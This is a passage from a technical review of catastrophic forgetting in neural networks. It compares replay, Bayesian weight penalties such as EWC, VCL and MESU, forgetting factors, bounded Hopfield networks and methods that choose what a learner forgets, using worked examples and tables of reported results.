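Replay can also preserve the wrong things. In the same experiments, it made models worse at predicting answers on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. It also made them worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. This was true even for older versions of the documentation, because much of the replayed text came from before PyTorch existed. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with NumPy, a library that dates back to 1995. These results from real data are good evidence for Kumar and colleagues' point that the value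 of old knowledge depends on what the learner has to do next.

Abbes and colleagues asked whether computation is better used for replay or for a larger model. They trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. A model with 560 million parameters and 50% replay reached about the same loss across the three languages as one with 1 billion parameters and no replay. Across all the sizes, their fitted curves suggest that 25% replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that increasing replay from 25% to 50% is not. They did not limit the size of the replay buffer, since they could keep it on disk.

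Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, report similar benefits for larger and more recent models. The table shows their results for continued pretraining on German text, with the same number of training tokens in each pair of runs:

| Model and share of old text | Loss on new German text | Rise in loss on general text | Drop in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
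| Qwen3.5-9B, 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
| Nemotron-30B, none | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 points |
| Nemotron-30B, 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, none | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 points |

Replay barely reduced new learning here, and the largest model even did better on German with it. Each setting had only one run, so the small differences may be chance. Even with replay, each model still lost between 2 and 5 points on the benchmarks to forgetting. Larger shares of old text reduced forgetting further, but the models learned less German. Some of that shortfall in German was temporary, since runs with a fixed share of old text kept improving when training continued, but they took up to 2.27 times as long to converge.

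A fixed share is also wasteful. *When to Review* (2026) points out that uniform replay can repeat examples the model still remembers and miss the ones it is likely to forget. Thede and colleagues therefore fill each batch with the highest-scoring passages, whether old or new. They score an old passage by how much the model's loss on it has risen since continued pretraining began, and a new passage by how far the model's loss on it exceeds that of a model trained only on the new domain. Replay starts near zero and reaches 19% to 32% of each batch by the end. On legal text, a model with 12 billion parameters learned as much as it did with a fixed 10% share, but its general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125.

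Scoring also takes computation, which the matched token counts leave out. The model has to read two candidate passages for every one it trains on. If reading a passage takes a third as much computation as training on it, as in Prabhu and colleagues' accounting, scoring adds about two thirds to the total, and the specialist model adds more. A developer can avoid much of this by letting a small model choose the batches for a larger one. Batches chosen by a 4-billion-parameter model worked well for one with 35 billion.

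### What if the old text is unavailable?

Developers who adapt someone else's model often can't get its original training data. The Qwen models in the table replayed Nemotron's training data as a substitute. This protected general knowledge well but protected reasoning less when the scoring method chose the passages, possibly because the substitute resembled Qwen's own training data less closely.

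A language model can also generate its own replay examples. In the method described in *Forgetting in Language Models*, the developer freezes a copy of the model before training on new data, samples text from the copy, and penalises the updated model for predicting that text differently. In one experiment, a small model learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when trained with self-generated examples. The method also worked when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, was learning to write code for hardware design. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text much like its original training data, and replaying this text almost entirely prevented a drop in its scores on general knowledge tests.

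Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters and only one new task, so they don't show that a model could rely on its own samples through a long series of updates, where errors in the samples might build up. Replay also doesn't add capacity to a model that has almost none to spare.

Replay can sometimes shorten training. Low learning rates also reduce forgetting, but they need many more steps to reach the same performance on the new data. With replay, the small models could train at a high learning rate without forgetting much, so they finished sooner. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that some old data can even improve performance on the new data, especially for small models, because it makes them less likely to memorise a small new dataset.

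### Is storage ever the real limit?

Prabhu and colleagues argue that storage is cheap and computation is the real limit, whereas much of the research on small buffers assumes that storage is expensive. They estimate that storing CLEAR, a large continual learning dataset, costs a few cents at Google's price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, while training on it once costs about $100. The gap is narrower in their own experiments, where storing the largest dataset costs about $10 a month and one budgeted training run costs $35, less than four months of storage.

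Their argument is stronger for language models. At about four bytes per token, 100 billion tokens of text take up 400 GB. Storing them at the same price would cost $8 a month, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a large model on them. The argument is weaker for phones, robots and headsets, which Harun and colleagues give as examples of devices with very little storage.

Cheap storage does not help when the law forbids a learner to keep old data, as with the hospital in Farquhar and Gal's example. Companies' own rules may also make data inaccessible after a few months. Li and colleagues acknowledge that old web data may expire and need removing, but they leave the cost of this out of their comparison.

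Prabhu and colleagues have two replies to the privacy argument, which researchers often base on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. First, a small buffer breaks a deletion rule as much as a large one, because it still holds real records and the algorithm decides which ones to keep. This is a good objection to experiments that cite privacy and then store a few images per class. Second, deleting the records does not guarantee privacy, because a trained network retains information about its data. Researchers have reconstructed many training examples from a network's weights alone.

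The second reply shows that deleting records may not be enough, but it doesn't make keeping them legal. It also casts doubt on generative replay as a way around the law, since a generator that imitates patient records well may reproduce some of them. A hospital that must delete its records and can't trust a generator needs a method that keeps only the model and a summary of which weights matter.

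## What does it cost to remember by Bayesian regularisation?

In principle, Bayes' rule gives the hospital the summary it needs. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights. The distribution before the learner sees some data is the prior, and the distribution afterwards is the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. With θ for the weights and D(1), …, D(t) for the datasets, the rule is

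p(θ | D(1), …, D(t)) ∝ p(D(t) | θ) × p(θ | D(1), …, D(t−1)).

The posterior from the earlier tasks becomes the prior for the new one, so the learner can delete each dataset after using it. It ends up with the same posterior it would have reached by training on all the data together, whatever the order of the tasks.

Nobody can compute or store the exact posterior of a neural network, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler. Sanati and colleagues prove that Bayesian learners don't forget, but they point out that the proof covers only exact updates, so it doesn't apply to these methods.

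### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The prior-focused methods all use roughly the same loss, which takes three steps to derive.

1. Take the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule. The product becomes a sum of two terms, the loss on the new data and −log p(θ | old data). The second term is a perfect substitute for the old data.
2. After training on the old tasks, the weights are at a minimum of the second term, θ*. The slope there is zero, so close to θ* the term is shaped like a bowl, and a quadratic function describes it well.
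3. Replace the second term with this quadratic.

The result is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2)(θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − θ*).

Σ is the covariance matrix of a Gaussian approximation to the old posterior. Its inverse, the precision matrix, describes how steeply the old loss rises as the weights move away from θ*. Bayes' rule implies λ = 1, but engineers usually tune λ to give old tasks more or less protection. Farquhar and Gal observe that the main prior-focused methods share this form and differ in how they estimate Σ.

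For a network with N weights, the full covariance matrix has N² entries. A million weights would need a trillion numbers, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Most methods therefore keep only the N diagonal entries of the precision matrix, which turns the penalty into a separate term for each weight, (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)². Each term acts like a spring that pulls the weight back to its old value, with Fᵢ setting the stiffness.

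The two-weight model from the first section shows what the diagonal leaves out. Suppose the learner trains on task B first, which maps the input (1, 1) to 0. The starting weights (0, 0) already solve it, and they could move a long way without raising the loss as long as w₁ + w₂ stays at zero. The full matrix captures this, but the diagonal shows only that changing either weight alone would raise the loss, so a penalty based on it pulls both weights towards zero.

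Now the learner trains on task A, which maps (1, 0) to 1. With the full matrix it reaches (1, −1) and solves both tasks. With the diagonal and λ = 1 it stops at (0.5, 0) and predicts 0.5 for both inputs, when the right answers are 1 and 0. A larger λ reduces the error on B but increases the error on A, and the two errors always add up to 1. The diagonal approximation causes this trade-off between remembering B and learning A.

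### Four ways to estimate which weights matter

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After each task, the learner works out how sensitive its predictions on that task's data are to each weight, by averaging squared gradients. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and near a minimum they approximate the curvature of the loss. On Permuted MNIST, a penalty that protected all weights equally left the network too little freedom to learn the second task, whereas EWC learned it and kept the first. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent without EWC never learned to play more than one, while an agent with EWC learned several. (The EWC agent also had a few parameters reserved for each game and a short-term replay buffer for each.)

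The original version adds a new penalty after every task and keeps the earlier ones. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, shows that this counts early tasks more than once. The weights learned on task B already reflect the penalty for leaving task A's solution, so penalising departures from both solutions counts A twice. Suppose three equally informative tasks each favour a different value of one weight. The correct compromise is the plain average of those values, but with separate penalties, A gets half the influence, B a sixth and C a third. Huszár instead uses a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, whose stiffness is the sum of the stiffnesses from all tasks. This also keeps storage from growing with the number of tasks.

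In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) measure each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards. At every step, the learner multiplies the weight's gradient by its change, which gives the weight's contribution to the fall in the loss. It sums these contributions over the task and divides the total by the square of the distance the weight moved. In the two-weight model, training on A moves w₁ from 0 to 1 and lowers the loss, ½(w₁ − 1)², from 0.5 to 0. The importance of w₁ is therefore 0.5 / 1² = 0.5, and the penalty, 0.5(w₁ − 1)², equals the old loss. In real networks, noisy gradients make the importances too high, so engineers usually have to scale the penalty down.

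Variational continual learning (VCL), from Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, stores a mean and a variance for each weight. For each new task it looks for the means and variances that fit the new data while keeping the new distribution close to the old one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each weight, part of this divergence is

(new mean − old mean)² / (2 × old variance),

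which is the same spring as before, with a stiffness of one over the old variance. The remaining part penalises changes in the variance. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* counts it as an advantage that VCL has fewer settings to tune than EWC, since tuning requires a validation set, which can be a burden when data arrive as a stream. The overview also describes a variant that saves memory by giving each hidden unit, rather than each weight, its own variance.

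*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) keeps some of the interactions that a diagonal leaves out. (A Laplace approximation is a Gaussian fitted to the curvature at a minimum, as in the derivation above.) The method ignores interactions between layers but approximates those within a layer by a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes the curvature at its outputs. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its full matrix would have 100 million entries, but the two small ones have 20,000 in total.

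| Method | Source of the importances | What the learner carries between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full Laplace approximation | Curvature for every pair of weights | N weights and about N² precisions |
| Original EWC | Average squared gradients | A set of old weights and importances for every task |
| EWC with a single penalty | The same, summed over tasks | N weights and N importances |
| Synaptic Intelligence | Each weight's contribution to the fall in the loss | N weights and N importances |
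| VCL | Variances fitted along with the means | N means and N variances |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | Two small matrices per layer | N weights, plus a² + b² numbers for a layer with a inputs and b outputs |

Including the interactions made a large difference in Ritter and colleagues' main experiment. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 versions of Permuted MNIST. The Kronecker-factored method averaged over 90% accuracy, almost as high as training on all the data together, and clearly beat the diagonal methods. It did best with λ = 3, when accuracy on the first and latest tasks was similar. With λ = 1 the network gradually forgot the first task, and with λ = 100 it remembered the first task better than it learned the latest. No value of λ gave the diagonal version an equally good balance.

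Ritter and colleagues also remeasured the curvature of all the old tasks at the latest weights, which requires the old data. This made no significant difference, so outdated measurements were not the main problem here. They may matter more on Split MNIST, where training on new digits probably moves the weights further.

Some developers now use these penalties on much larger models. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies the diagonal and Kronecker-factored versions to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a large pretrained model by training only a small set of parameters. This makes N small, so the precision matrix takes less memory.

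All the diagonal methods need little extra computation. The penalty takes a few operations per weight at each step, whereas replaying old data for half of every batch doubles the computation needed to train on the new data. The main drawback of the diagonal methods is that they limit how well the network remembers and learns.

### How errors build up over tasks

The approximation from one task becomes the starting point for the next, so any information it loses is lost permanently. Nguyen and colleagues worried that repeated approximation would make VCL forget old tasks, so they added a small store of old examples. Henning, Cervera and colleagues write in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) that the errors are "recursively amplified", and that the result depends on the order of the tasks, their similarity and the type of distribution the method uses.

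*On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a more accurate posterior would prevent forgetting, and found that the network still forgot. The network had only ten hidden units and learned five simple tasks in sequence, each of which was to separate two classes of points on a plane. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples to pass the posterior on to the next task. The network had enough capacity for all five tasks, since training on them together gave 100% accuracy. When it learned them in sequence, it did little better than VCL with a single output layer.

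Kessler and colleagues attribute the failure to the mixture, which gave too little probability to weights that later tasks needed. Their experiment shows how hard it is to store a posterior accurately, even for a tiny network, and is therefore not evidence against exact Bayesian updating. The parts of the posterior that matter for future tasks may look unimportant when the learner summarises it. The memory bounds of Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng arise from a similar problem.

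Replay avoids the problem by re-estimating the fit to old data, instead of relying on a stored summary. Farquhar and Gal put the two approaches into a single framework in their companion paper. The connection between them follows from an identity, in which q is the learner's current distribution over the weights:

KL(q ‖ posterior from old data) = KL(q ‖ original prior) − E_q[log p(old data | θ)] + constant.

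A prior-focused method penalises the left side and a likelihood-focused method the right side, where the middle term measures how well the current model fits the old data. Both give the same answer with exact quantities, so they can differ only in their approximations. A hybrid of the two should keep its replay examples separate from those that shaped the prior, or it will count the same data twice. VCL with stored examples is a hybrid of this kind.

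The updated prior added nothing to this hybrid on single-headed Split MNIST. On Permuted MNIST, however, Farquhar and Gal found that VCL did well without stored images, while stored images alone did poorly, so VCL's prior held useful information. An approximate posterior can therefore preserve old skills, but how well depends heavily on the tasks.

Farquhar and Gal also suggest that poor uncertainty estimates may explain VCL's failure on Split MNIST, since the estimates stopped separating seen from unseen data after the first task. If a posterior is confident about the wrong weights, the penalty will protect those weights. Their evidence is only a correlation, because the generative replay model, whose estimates stayed reliable, also trained on imitations of the old digits. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly concludes that neither VCL's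 kind of approximation nor Laplace's captures enough of the posterior for sequential updating.

### Why a Bayesian learner becomes stiff

The second cost would remain even with a perfect posterior. Each task adds its precision to the total, so the penalty for changing the weights grows and they move less with each new task. Ritter and colleagues consider this desirable, and expect most directions in a network's weight space to remain flexible enough for new tasks. It is desirable if all the data come from one unchanging source, but if the source changes, the learner will adapt too slowly.

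For example, suppose a learner estimates a single average from noisy observations, each with a variance of 1 and therefore a precision of 1. The learner's prior also has a precision of 1.

1. After 99 observations, the learner's total precision is 1 + 99 = 100.
2. The next observation contributes 1 part in 101, so it moves the estimate by about 1% of the gap between them.
3. Now the true average shifts from 0 to 1. Ignoring noise, after n more observations the estimate is n / (100 + n). It takes 100 observations to get halfway.

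A forgetting factor speeds this up. Suppose the learner multiplies its old precision by 0.9 before adding 1 for each new observation. The precision then settles at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and each observation moves the estimate 10% of the way towards the observed value. After n observations, the estimate has covered 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the shift, so it gets halfway in about 7 observations.

Forgetting makes the estimate noisier. When the average isn't changing, the estimate's variance is about 0.053 with forgetting, compared with 0.01 after 99 observations without it. If the average shifts by 1, the learner that forgets still has the lower expected squared error for about 345 observations. If the average shifts by only 0.1, the learner that forgets would do worse throughout, because the learner that never forgets would have an error of at most about 0.02.

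A learner that forgets in this way can still be Bayesian. Multiplying the precision by 0.9 makes the learner less certain, as it should be if the average may have moved since the last observation. In the long run, a factor of 0.9 is optimal for an average that takes a random step with a variance of 1/90 before each observation. The stiff learner also applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it assumes that the average never moves. Kessler and colleagues make the same point with data that average −1 for the first half of a stream and 1 for the second. With exact updating, the estimate ends near 0, which is wrong for both halves. They conclude that a learner needs a model of how its data change.

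The learner in this example becomes stiff even though it has enough capacity, since a single number can represent any average. The same thing happens in neural networks. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, trained networks on ordinary MNIST for 1,000 passes through the data. With FOO-VB Diagonal, a Bayesian method that never forgets, the variances of the weights collapsed even though there was only one task to learn. With less variance, the weights moved less in response to new data, and the network lost its ability to recognise unfamiliar images.

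When the tasks do change, stiffening and limited capacity can both reduce learning. Bonnet and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on 200 versions of Permuted MNIST. By the end, FOO-VB Diagonal reached only about 70% accuracy on each new task immediately after training on it. The reduction can also be small. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on permuted and rotated digits and made new tasks only slightly harder to learn.

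The loss is larger on Atari games. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) trained agents on several games in turn and compared their scores on a new game with those of an agent trained only on that game. Agents with EWC reached 50% to 55% of that score, while agents with no protection reached 98% to 125%. EWC's scores were about as low after one earlier game as after five, so the penalty from a single, very different game was apparently enough to cause the loss. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that accumulated penalties constrain the network too much, but accumulation can't be the whole explanation. On a set of similar mazes, by contrast, earlier training helped agents learn a new maze even with the penalty.

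### Building forgetting into the update

Schwarz and colleagues' answer was online EWC, which keeps a single penalty and lets old importances fade. After task i, the running total F* becomes

F*(i) = γ F*(i−1) + F(i),

where F(i) holds the importances from the new task and γ is a forgetting factor below 1. During the next task, the penalty uses γF*. If all tasks matter equally, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) times the importance of one task, or 20 times with γ = 0.95. When the learner trains on its fiftieth task, the first counts for 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8% of its original weight.

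Schwarz and colleagues used γ partly to handle tasks that return, by removing some of the old estimate before adding a new one. They also defend forgetting directly, writing that forgetting older tasks "is necessary to make space for learning newer ones" because the model's capacity is fixed. They call gradual, controlled forgetting "graceful". Kumar and colleagues made the general argument five years later.

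Progress & Compress also separates learning a new task from remembering old ones. One network learns the new task without any penalty, using features from a second network that holds the old skills. The second network then learns to imitate the first, while online EWC protects its old skills. On new Atari games, the first network reached 125% to 129% of the score of an agent trained on that game alone, provided it started each game with fresh weights.

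Schwarz and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, one alphabet at a time, and went through the whole sequence up to five times:

| Method | Accuracy after one pass | Accuracy after five passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |
| No protection | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.2 million |
| Original EWC | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
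| Online EWC, γ = 0.95 | 70.0% | 79.2% | 0.4 million |
| Progress & Compress, γ = 0.99 | 70.3% | 82.8% | 0.7 million |

The original EWC needed about twice as many parameters as 50 separate networks and was 21 points less accurate after one pass, so it is hard to justify if task labels are available. Online EWC did at least as well as the original with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. Its lead after one pass is within the variation between task orders, so its clearest benefit is that it uses less memory. Online EWC also favours recent tasks. When Schwarz and colleagues trained a very small network on five versions of Permuted MNIST, the original EWC remembered the first one better.

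Bonnet and colleagues build forgetting into Bayes' rule. Their method, MESU, approximates the posterior given only the last W batches of data. At each step, an exact update would multiply in the evidence from the new batch and divide out the evidence from the oldest one. Because the learner no longer has the oldest batch, they assume that every batch contributed equally and remove 1/W of the accumulated evidence. Old batches therefore fade gradually instead of dropping out abruptly after W steps, much as they would with a forgetting factor of 1 − 1/W.

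MESU stores a mean and a variance for each weight, and uses the variance as that weight's learning rate. It also pulls each weight gently back towards the original prior, so weights that no longer matter become free to learn again. If H is the curvature that one batch contributes, the variance settles at

1 / (W × H + 1 / prior variance)

instead of shrinking to zero. In the example of the single average, with W = 10, this comes to 1/11, so each observation moves the estimate by about 9% of the gap. MESU has to sample the weights several times for each prediction, and Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that this could become expensive in very large networks.

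On the 200 versions of Permuted MNIST, MESU averaged 91.4% on the tasks within its memory window, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for Synaptic Intelligence, although only the other two were given the task boundaries. On photographs of five animal families, with new species in each task, it still scored 93% on the first task after learning three, while ordinary training scored 72%. These are good results, but fading fixes stiffness without making the diagonal approximation more accurate. None of the experiments requires the network to distinguish between classes it learned at different times, which is where the prior-focused methods failed on Split MNIST.

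*Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) extends the same principle to networks whose weights can take only two values. The learner stores the probability of each value for every weight. Without forgetting, these probabilities approach 0 or 1 over a long, changing stream, and the weights stop changing.

Henning and colleagues give each task its own posterior over the main network's weights, rather than using one posterior for all tasks. They train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce these posteriors, and penalise changes in those it produces for old tasks. The hypernetwork can have fewer parameters than the main network, and it forgot almost nothing in their experiments. Without task labels, however, the difficulty of working out which task a new input belongs to still limits accuracy.

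Online EWC and MESU both discount evidence by age, whether or not it is still useful. A wind turbine controller using either method would gradually lose what it learned about winter storms over the summer, even though it would need that knowledge again next winter.

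## How can a learner choose what to forget?

The age of knowledge is very easy to measure, but it is a crude guide to what a learner can safely forget. More selective rules are based on how often knowledge has been useful, how strongly the network depends on it, or whether it hinders new learning. These rules need more bookkeeping, and each fails differently when the future stops resembling the past.

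### Losing the oldest memories first

In the 1980s, physicists worked out what a network loses when it forgets by age, using the Hopfield network, a model simple enough to analyse. It stores patterns in N neurons, each either +1 or −1, with a weighted connection between every pair. To store a pattern, the network raises the weights between neurons with equal values and lowers the others by the same amount. To recall the pattern, it starts from a damaged copy, and each neuron in turn takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others until nothing changes.

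Every stored pattern slightly disturbs the recall of the others. Since all the patterns are equally strong, they fail together when the disturbance becomes too large. For random patterns, this happens at about 0.138 patterns per neuron, so a network of 1,000 neurons can recall about 138 patterns, but if it stores many more, it recalls none. Nadal, Toulouse and colleagues (1988), in *Neural networks*, call this "total confusion" and describe two schemes from 1986 that avoid it by erasing older patterns.

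One of them comes from Parisi (1986), in *A memory which forgets*, and simply puts a limit, A, on the strength of each connection. With 1,000 neurons and A = 0.35, it works like this:

1. Each new pattern moves every connection up or down by 1/√1000, or about 0.03, so a connection can go from zero to its limit in 11 steps.
2. A connection at its limit ignores any push further out but still responds to a push inwards. Two connections with different histories can therefore end up at the same strength.
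3. After enough patterns, a connection's strength depends only on the recent pushes, and the older patterns have left no trace in it.

*Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) shows that interference is the same for patterns of every age, so the network loses old patterns only because their traces fade. A low limit makes them fade quickly. A high limit preserves so many old traces that they interfere with one another too much, and when the limit A is above 0.755, the network can't recall even the newest pattern. The best limit is about 0.35, at which a network of N neurons recalls its last 0.04N patterns, or 40 patterns with 1,000 neurons. *Forgetting memories and their attractiveness* (Marinari, 2019) shows that patterns also become harder to recover before they disappear, because the range of damaged copies from which the network can recover a pattern shrinks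 exponentially with the pattern's age.

The other scheme, from Nadal and co-workers, amounts to a forgetting factor. For 1,000 neurons, the network multiplies all its connections by about 0.992 before adding each new pattern. *Solvable models of working memories* (Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse, 1986) proves that any such fading reduces capacity. A pattern is readable only if it is strong enough to stand out from the total interference. The most efficient network gives each readable pattern only the strength it needs and keeps nothing else, as a Hopfield network does when it stops learning at its limit. A fading network stores the newest patterns more strongly than necessary and still carries traces of patterns it can no longer read. When recall has to be nearly perfect, the paper's formulas imply that the best fading network holds 1/e, or 37%, as many patterns as a Hopfield network. Unreadable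 patterns also cause 37% of its interference, but the match is a coincidence.

Repetition protects a pattern, because each presentation adds to what is left of the last one. By the same formulas, the longest safe gap between repetitions at the best setting is nearly twice as long as the network remembers a pattern it saw once. The network therefore keeps frequent patterns without needing a rule to recognise them. It would keep a wind turbine's winter data only if that gap were long enough to cover the rest of the year.

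Even 0.04N is optimistic for real devices, because Parisi's steps get finer as the network grows. At A = 0.35, a connection needs 23 possible strengths in a network of 1,000 neurons and 701 in a network of a million. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, cites an estimate that biological synapses have at most 26. Suppose a connection has only two strengths, and each new memory rewrites it with probability q. The trace of a memory after t later ones is then proportional to

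q(1 − q)^t.

With q = 0.5, a memory's trace starts 50 times stronger than with q = 0.01, but after six more memories it is the weaker of the two. If connections change readily, a memory's lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the number of connections.

Fusi describes a much better design, in which each connection has a chain of hidden variables that range from fast to slow. New memories change the fast end, the changes spread gradually to the slow end, and the slow variables pull the fast ones back towards older values. Memory lifetime grows in proportion to the number of connections, and traces fade roughly as 1/√t instead of exponentially. The chain needs only a few extra variables per connection, but it works less well when strengthening and weakening are out of balance.

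A network can also recover lost capacity by erasing states it was never trained to store. In *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026) let the network settle from a random starting state, then slightly weaken whatever state it reached, which is often a mixture of several patterns. They repeat this many times.

| Network | Patterns it can recall | When it stores too many |
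|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | 0.138N | Recalls none |
| Hopfield with dreaming | Roughly 0.86N | Recalls none |
| Limited connections | 0.043N | Still recalls recent ones |
| Limited connections with dreaming | 0.139N | Still recalls recent ones |

Dreaming roughly triples the capacity of the limited network, but too much of it erases everything. Each dream also requires running the network until it settles. The version that alternates learning with dreaming keeps drawing patterns from the whole set, including old ones, which a continual learner usually can't do.

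### Keeping what the learner will probably need

People also forget old material, and Anderson and Schooler (1991) argue in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* that the rate is sensible. In their theory, a memory system estimates the probability p that each memory is needed now. It considers memories from the highest p to the lowest and stops when pG < C, where G is the gain from finding the right memory and C is the cost of considering one more. Old and rarely used memories should therefore be harder to recall if they are needed less often.

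To measure what people need to remember, they counted words in two years of *New York Times* headlines, words that adults said to children, and the senders of one author's email over nearly five years. Each headline word, for example, requires the reader to remember what it refers to. They then checked how a word's or sender's appearances in the previous 100 days (or 100 utterances, for speech) predicted whether it would appear in the next one.

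In all three sources, the odds that an item would appear again fell as a power of the time since it last appeared, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email. Human forgetting has the same general form. When Hermann Ebbinghaus relearned nonsense syllables in his nineteenth-century experiments, the share of effort he saved fell as a power of the delay, with an exponent of 0.126. The theory predicts that both curves are power functions, but not that their exponents match.

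A forgetting factor makes old evidence fade exponentially, but the fitted curve for headlines falls much more slowly at long delays. On that curve, a word last seen one day ago has a 12% chance of appearing, a word last seen ten days ago has a 2.6% chance, and a word last seen 100 days ago still has a 0.5% chance. An exponential curve that matches the first two figures puts the chance at 100 days at about one in a billion. If a learner's world resembles these sources, a fixed forgetting factor that suits recent material will discard old material far too thoroughly.

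The spacing of past uses also matters. Anderson and Schooler looked at items that had appeared exactly twice in the window. When the two appearances were close together, the odds of another fell quickly, with an exponent of 0.49 for headlines. When they were at least ten days apart, the exponent was only 0.20. Widely spaced mentions suggest a lasting subject rather than a passing story. In experiments on human memory, spaced study likewise improves recall after long delays. *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) tests this account on tweets and Reddit comments, and reports that existing mathematical models of memory fitted the detailed patterns poorly. A new model did better, partly because it included the span of time over which an item had occurred.

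This evidence supports using more than age to decide what to forget, but it doesn't give a complete rule for deletion. The match between memory and environment is a correlation, and Anderson and Schooler concede that it could be accidental, though they believe the environment shaped memory. Their rule is also about what to retrieve, and a failure to retrieve can be temporary. A person who fails to recall a name may remember it an hour later, but a learner that has overwritten the name can't. A rule for deletion also has to account for the stakes, as the keep-or-relearn rule does, because a fire drill and a weather report may be equally rare even though forgetting the drill could do more harm.

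Keeping a history of use is easy when memories are separate records, each with a few dates attached. It is much harder in a neural network, where many skills share the same weights.

### Protecting the weights that matter

For shared weights, a learner can estimate importance instead. Memory Aware Synapses, a method that Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues published in 2018, measures how much the network's output would change if a weight changed slightly. For each input x, it takes the squared length of the output vector F(x) and computes the gradient with respect to each weight. The importance of weight i is the average size of that gradient:

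Ωᵢ = average over x of |∂‖F(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ|.

The learner then adds the same spring-like penalty as EWC, with Ωᵢ as the stiffness. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so the learner can update its importances on unlabelled data while it is in use. A robot that spends its time in kitchens can protect what it uses there and forget the rest. Measuring importance takes one extra pass through a sample of data and requires storing one number per weight.

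In the two-weight model from the first section, the method works well if task A comes first but fails if task B does. After training on A, the output for A's input is 1. Only w₁ affects this output, so the method protects w₁ alone, and training on B leads to (1, −1), which solves both tasks. If B comes first, the starting weights (0, 0) already give the correct output of 0. The gradient of the squared output is then zero, so the method protects neither weight, and training on A destroys the solution to B. Real networks seldom output exactly zero everywhere, but the example shows that the measure treats a strong response as an important one.

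The robot would also lose its outdoor skills if it stayed in kitchens for a long time and the method let the importance of those skills fade. Measuring importance on recent data amounts to predicting that the same kind of data will continue.

### Dropping knowledge that gets in the way

Old knowledge can interfere with new learning as well as take up space. Researchers call it negative transfer when a network learns a new task worse from its old weights than from random ones. A method that preserves the old weights makes this problem worse. In *AFEC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed a method for this case, inspired by evidence that animals actively forget memories that conflict with new ones.

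They start from the Bayesian posterior for the old tasks and dilute it:

p(θ | old data)^(1−β) × p(θ)^β / Z.

Here p(θ) is the original prior, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much to forget. With β = 0 the learner keeps everything, and with β = 1 it goes back to the original prior. After a Gaussian approximation, this leads to the loss

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² + (λₑ/2) Σ Fₑ,ᵢ(θᵢ − θₑ,ᵢ*)².

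The first two terms come from EWC. To get the third, the learner first trains a separate set of weights, θₑ*, on the new task alone and measures which of them matter to that task (Fₑ). It then trains the main network, with one penalty pulling it towards the old solution and the other towards θₑ*. A weight that matters only to the old tasks stays near its old value, while one that matters only to the new task can move freely. The learner discards the separate weights afterwards, so long-term storage doesn't grow.

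The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of each sequence, with task labels supplied:

| Test | No protection | EWC | AFEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks grouped by meaning | 28.4% | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 random tasks | 33.5% | 69.2% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100, 22 tasks | 37.8% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| Bird species, pretrained network, 10 tasks | 78.1% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
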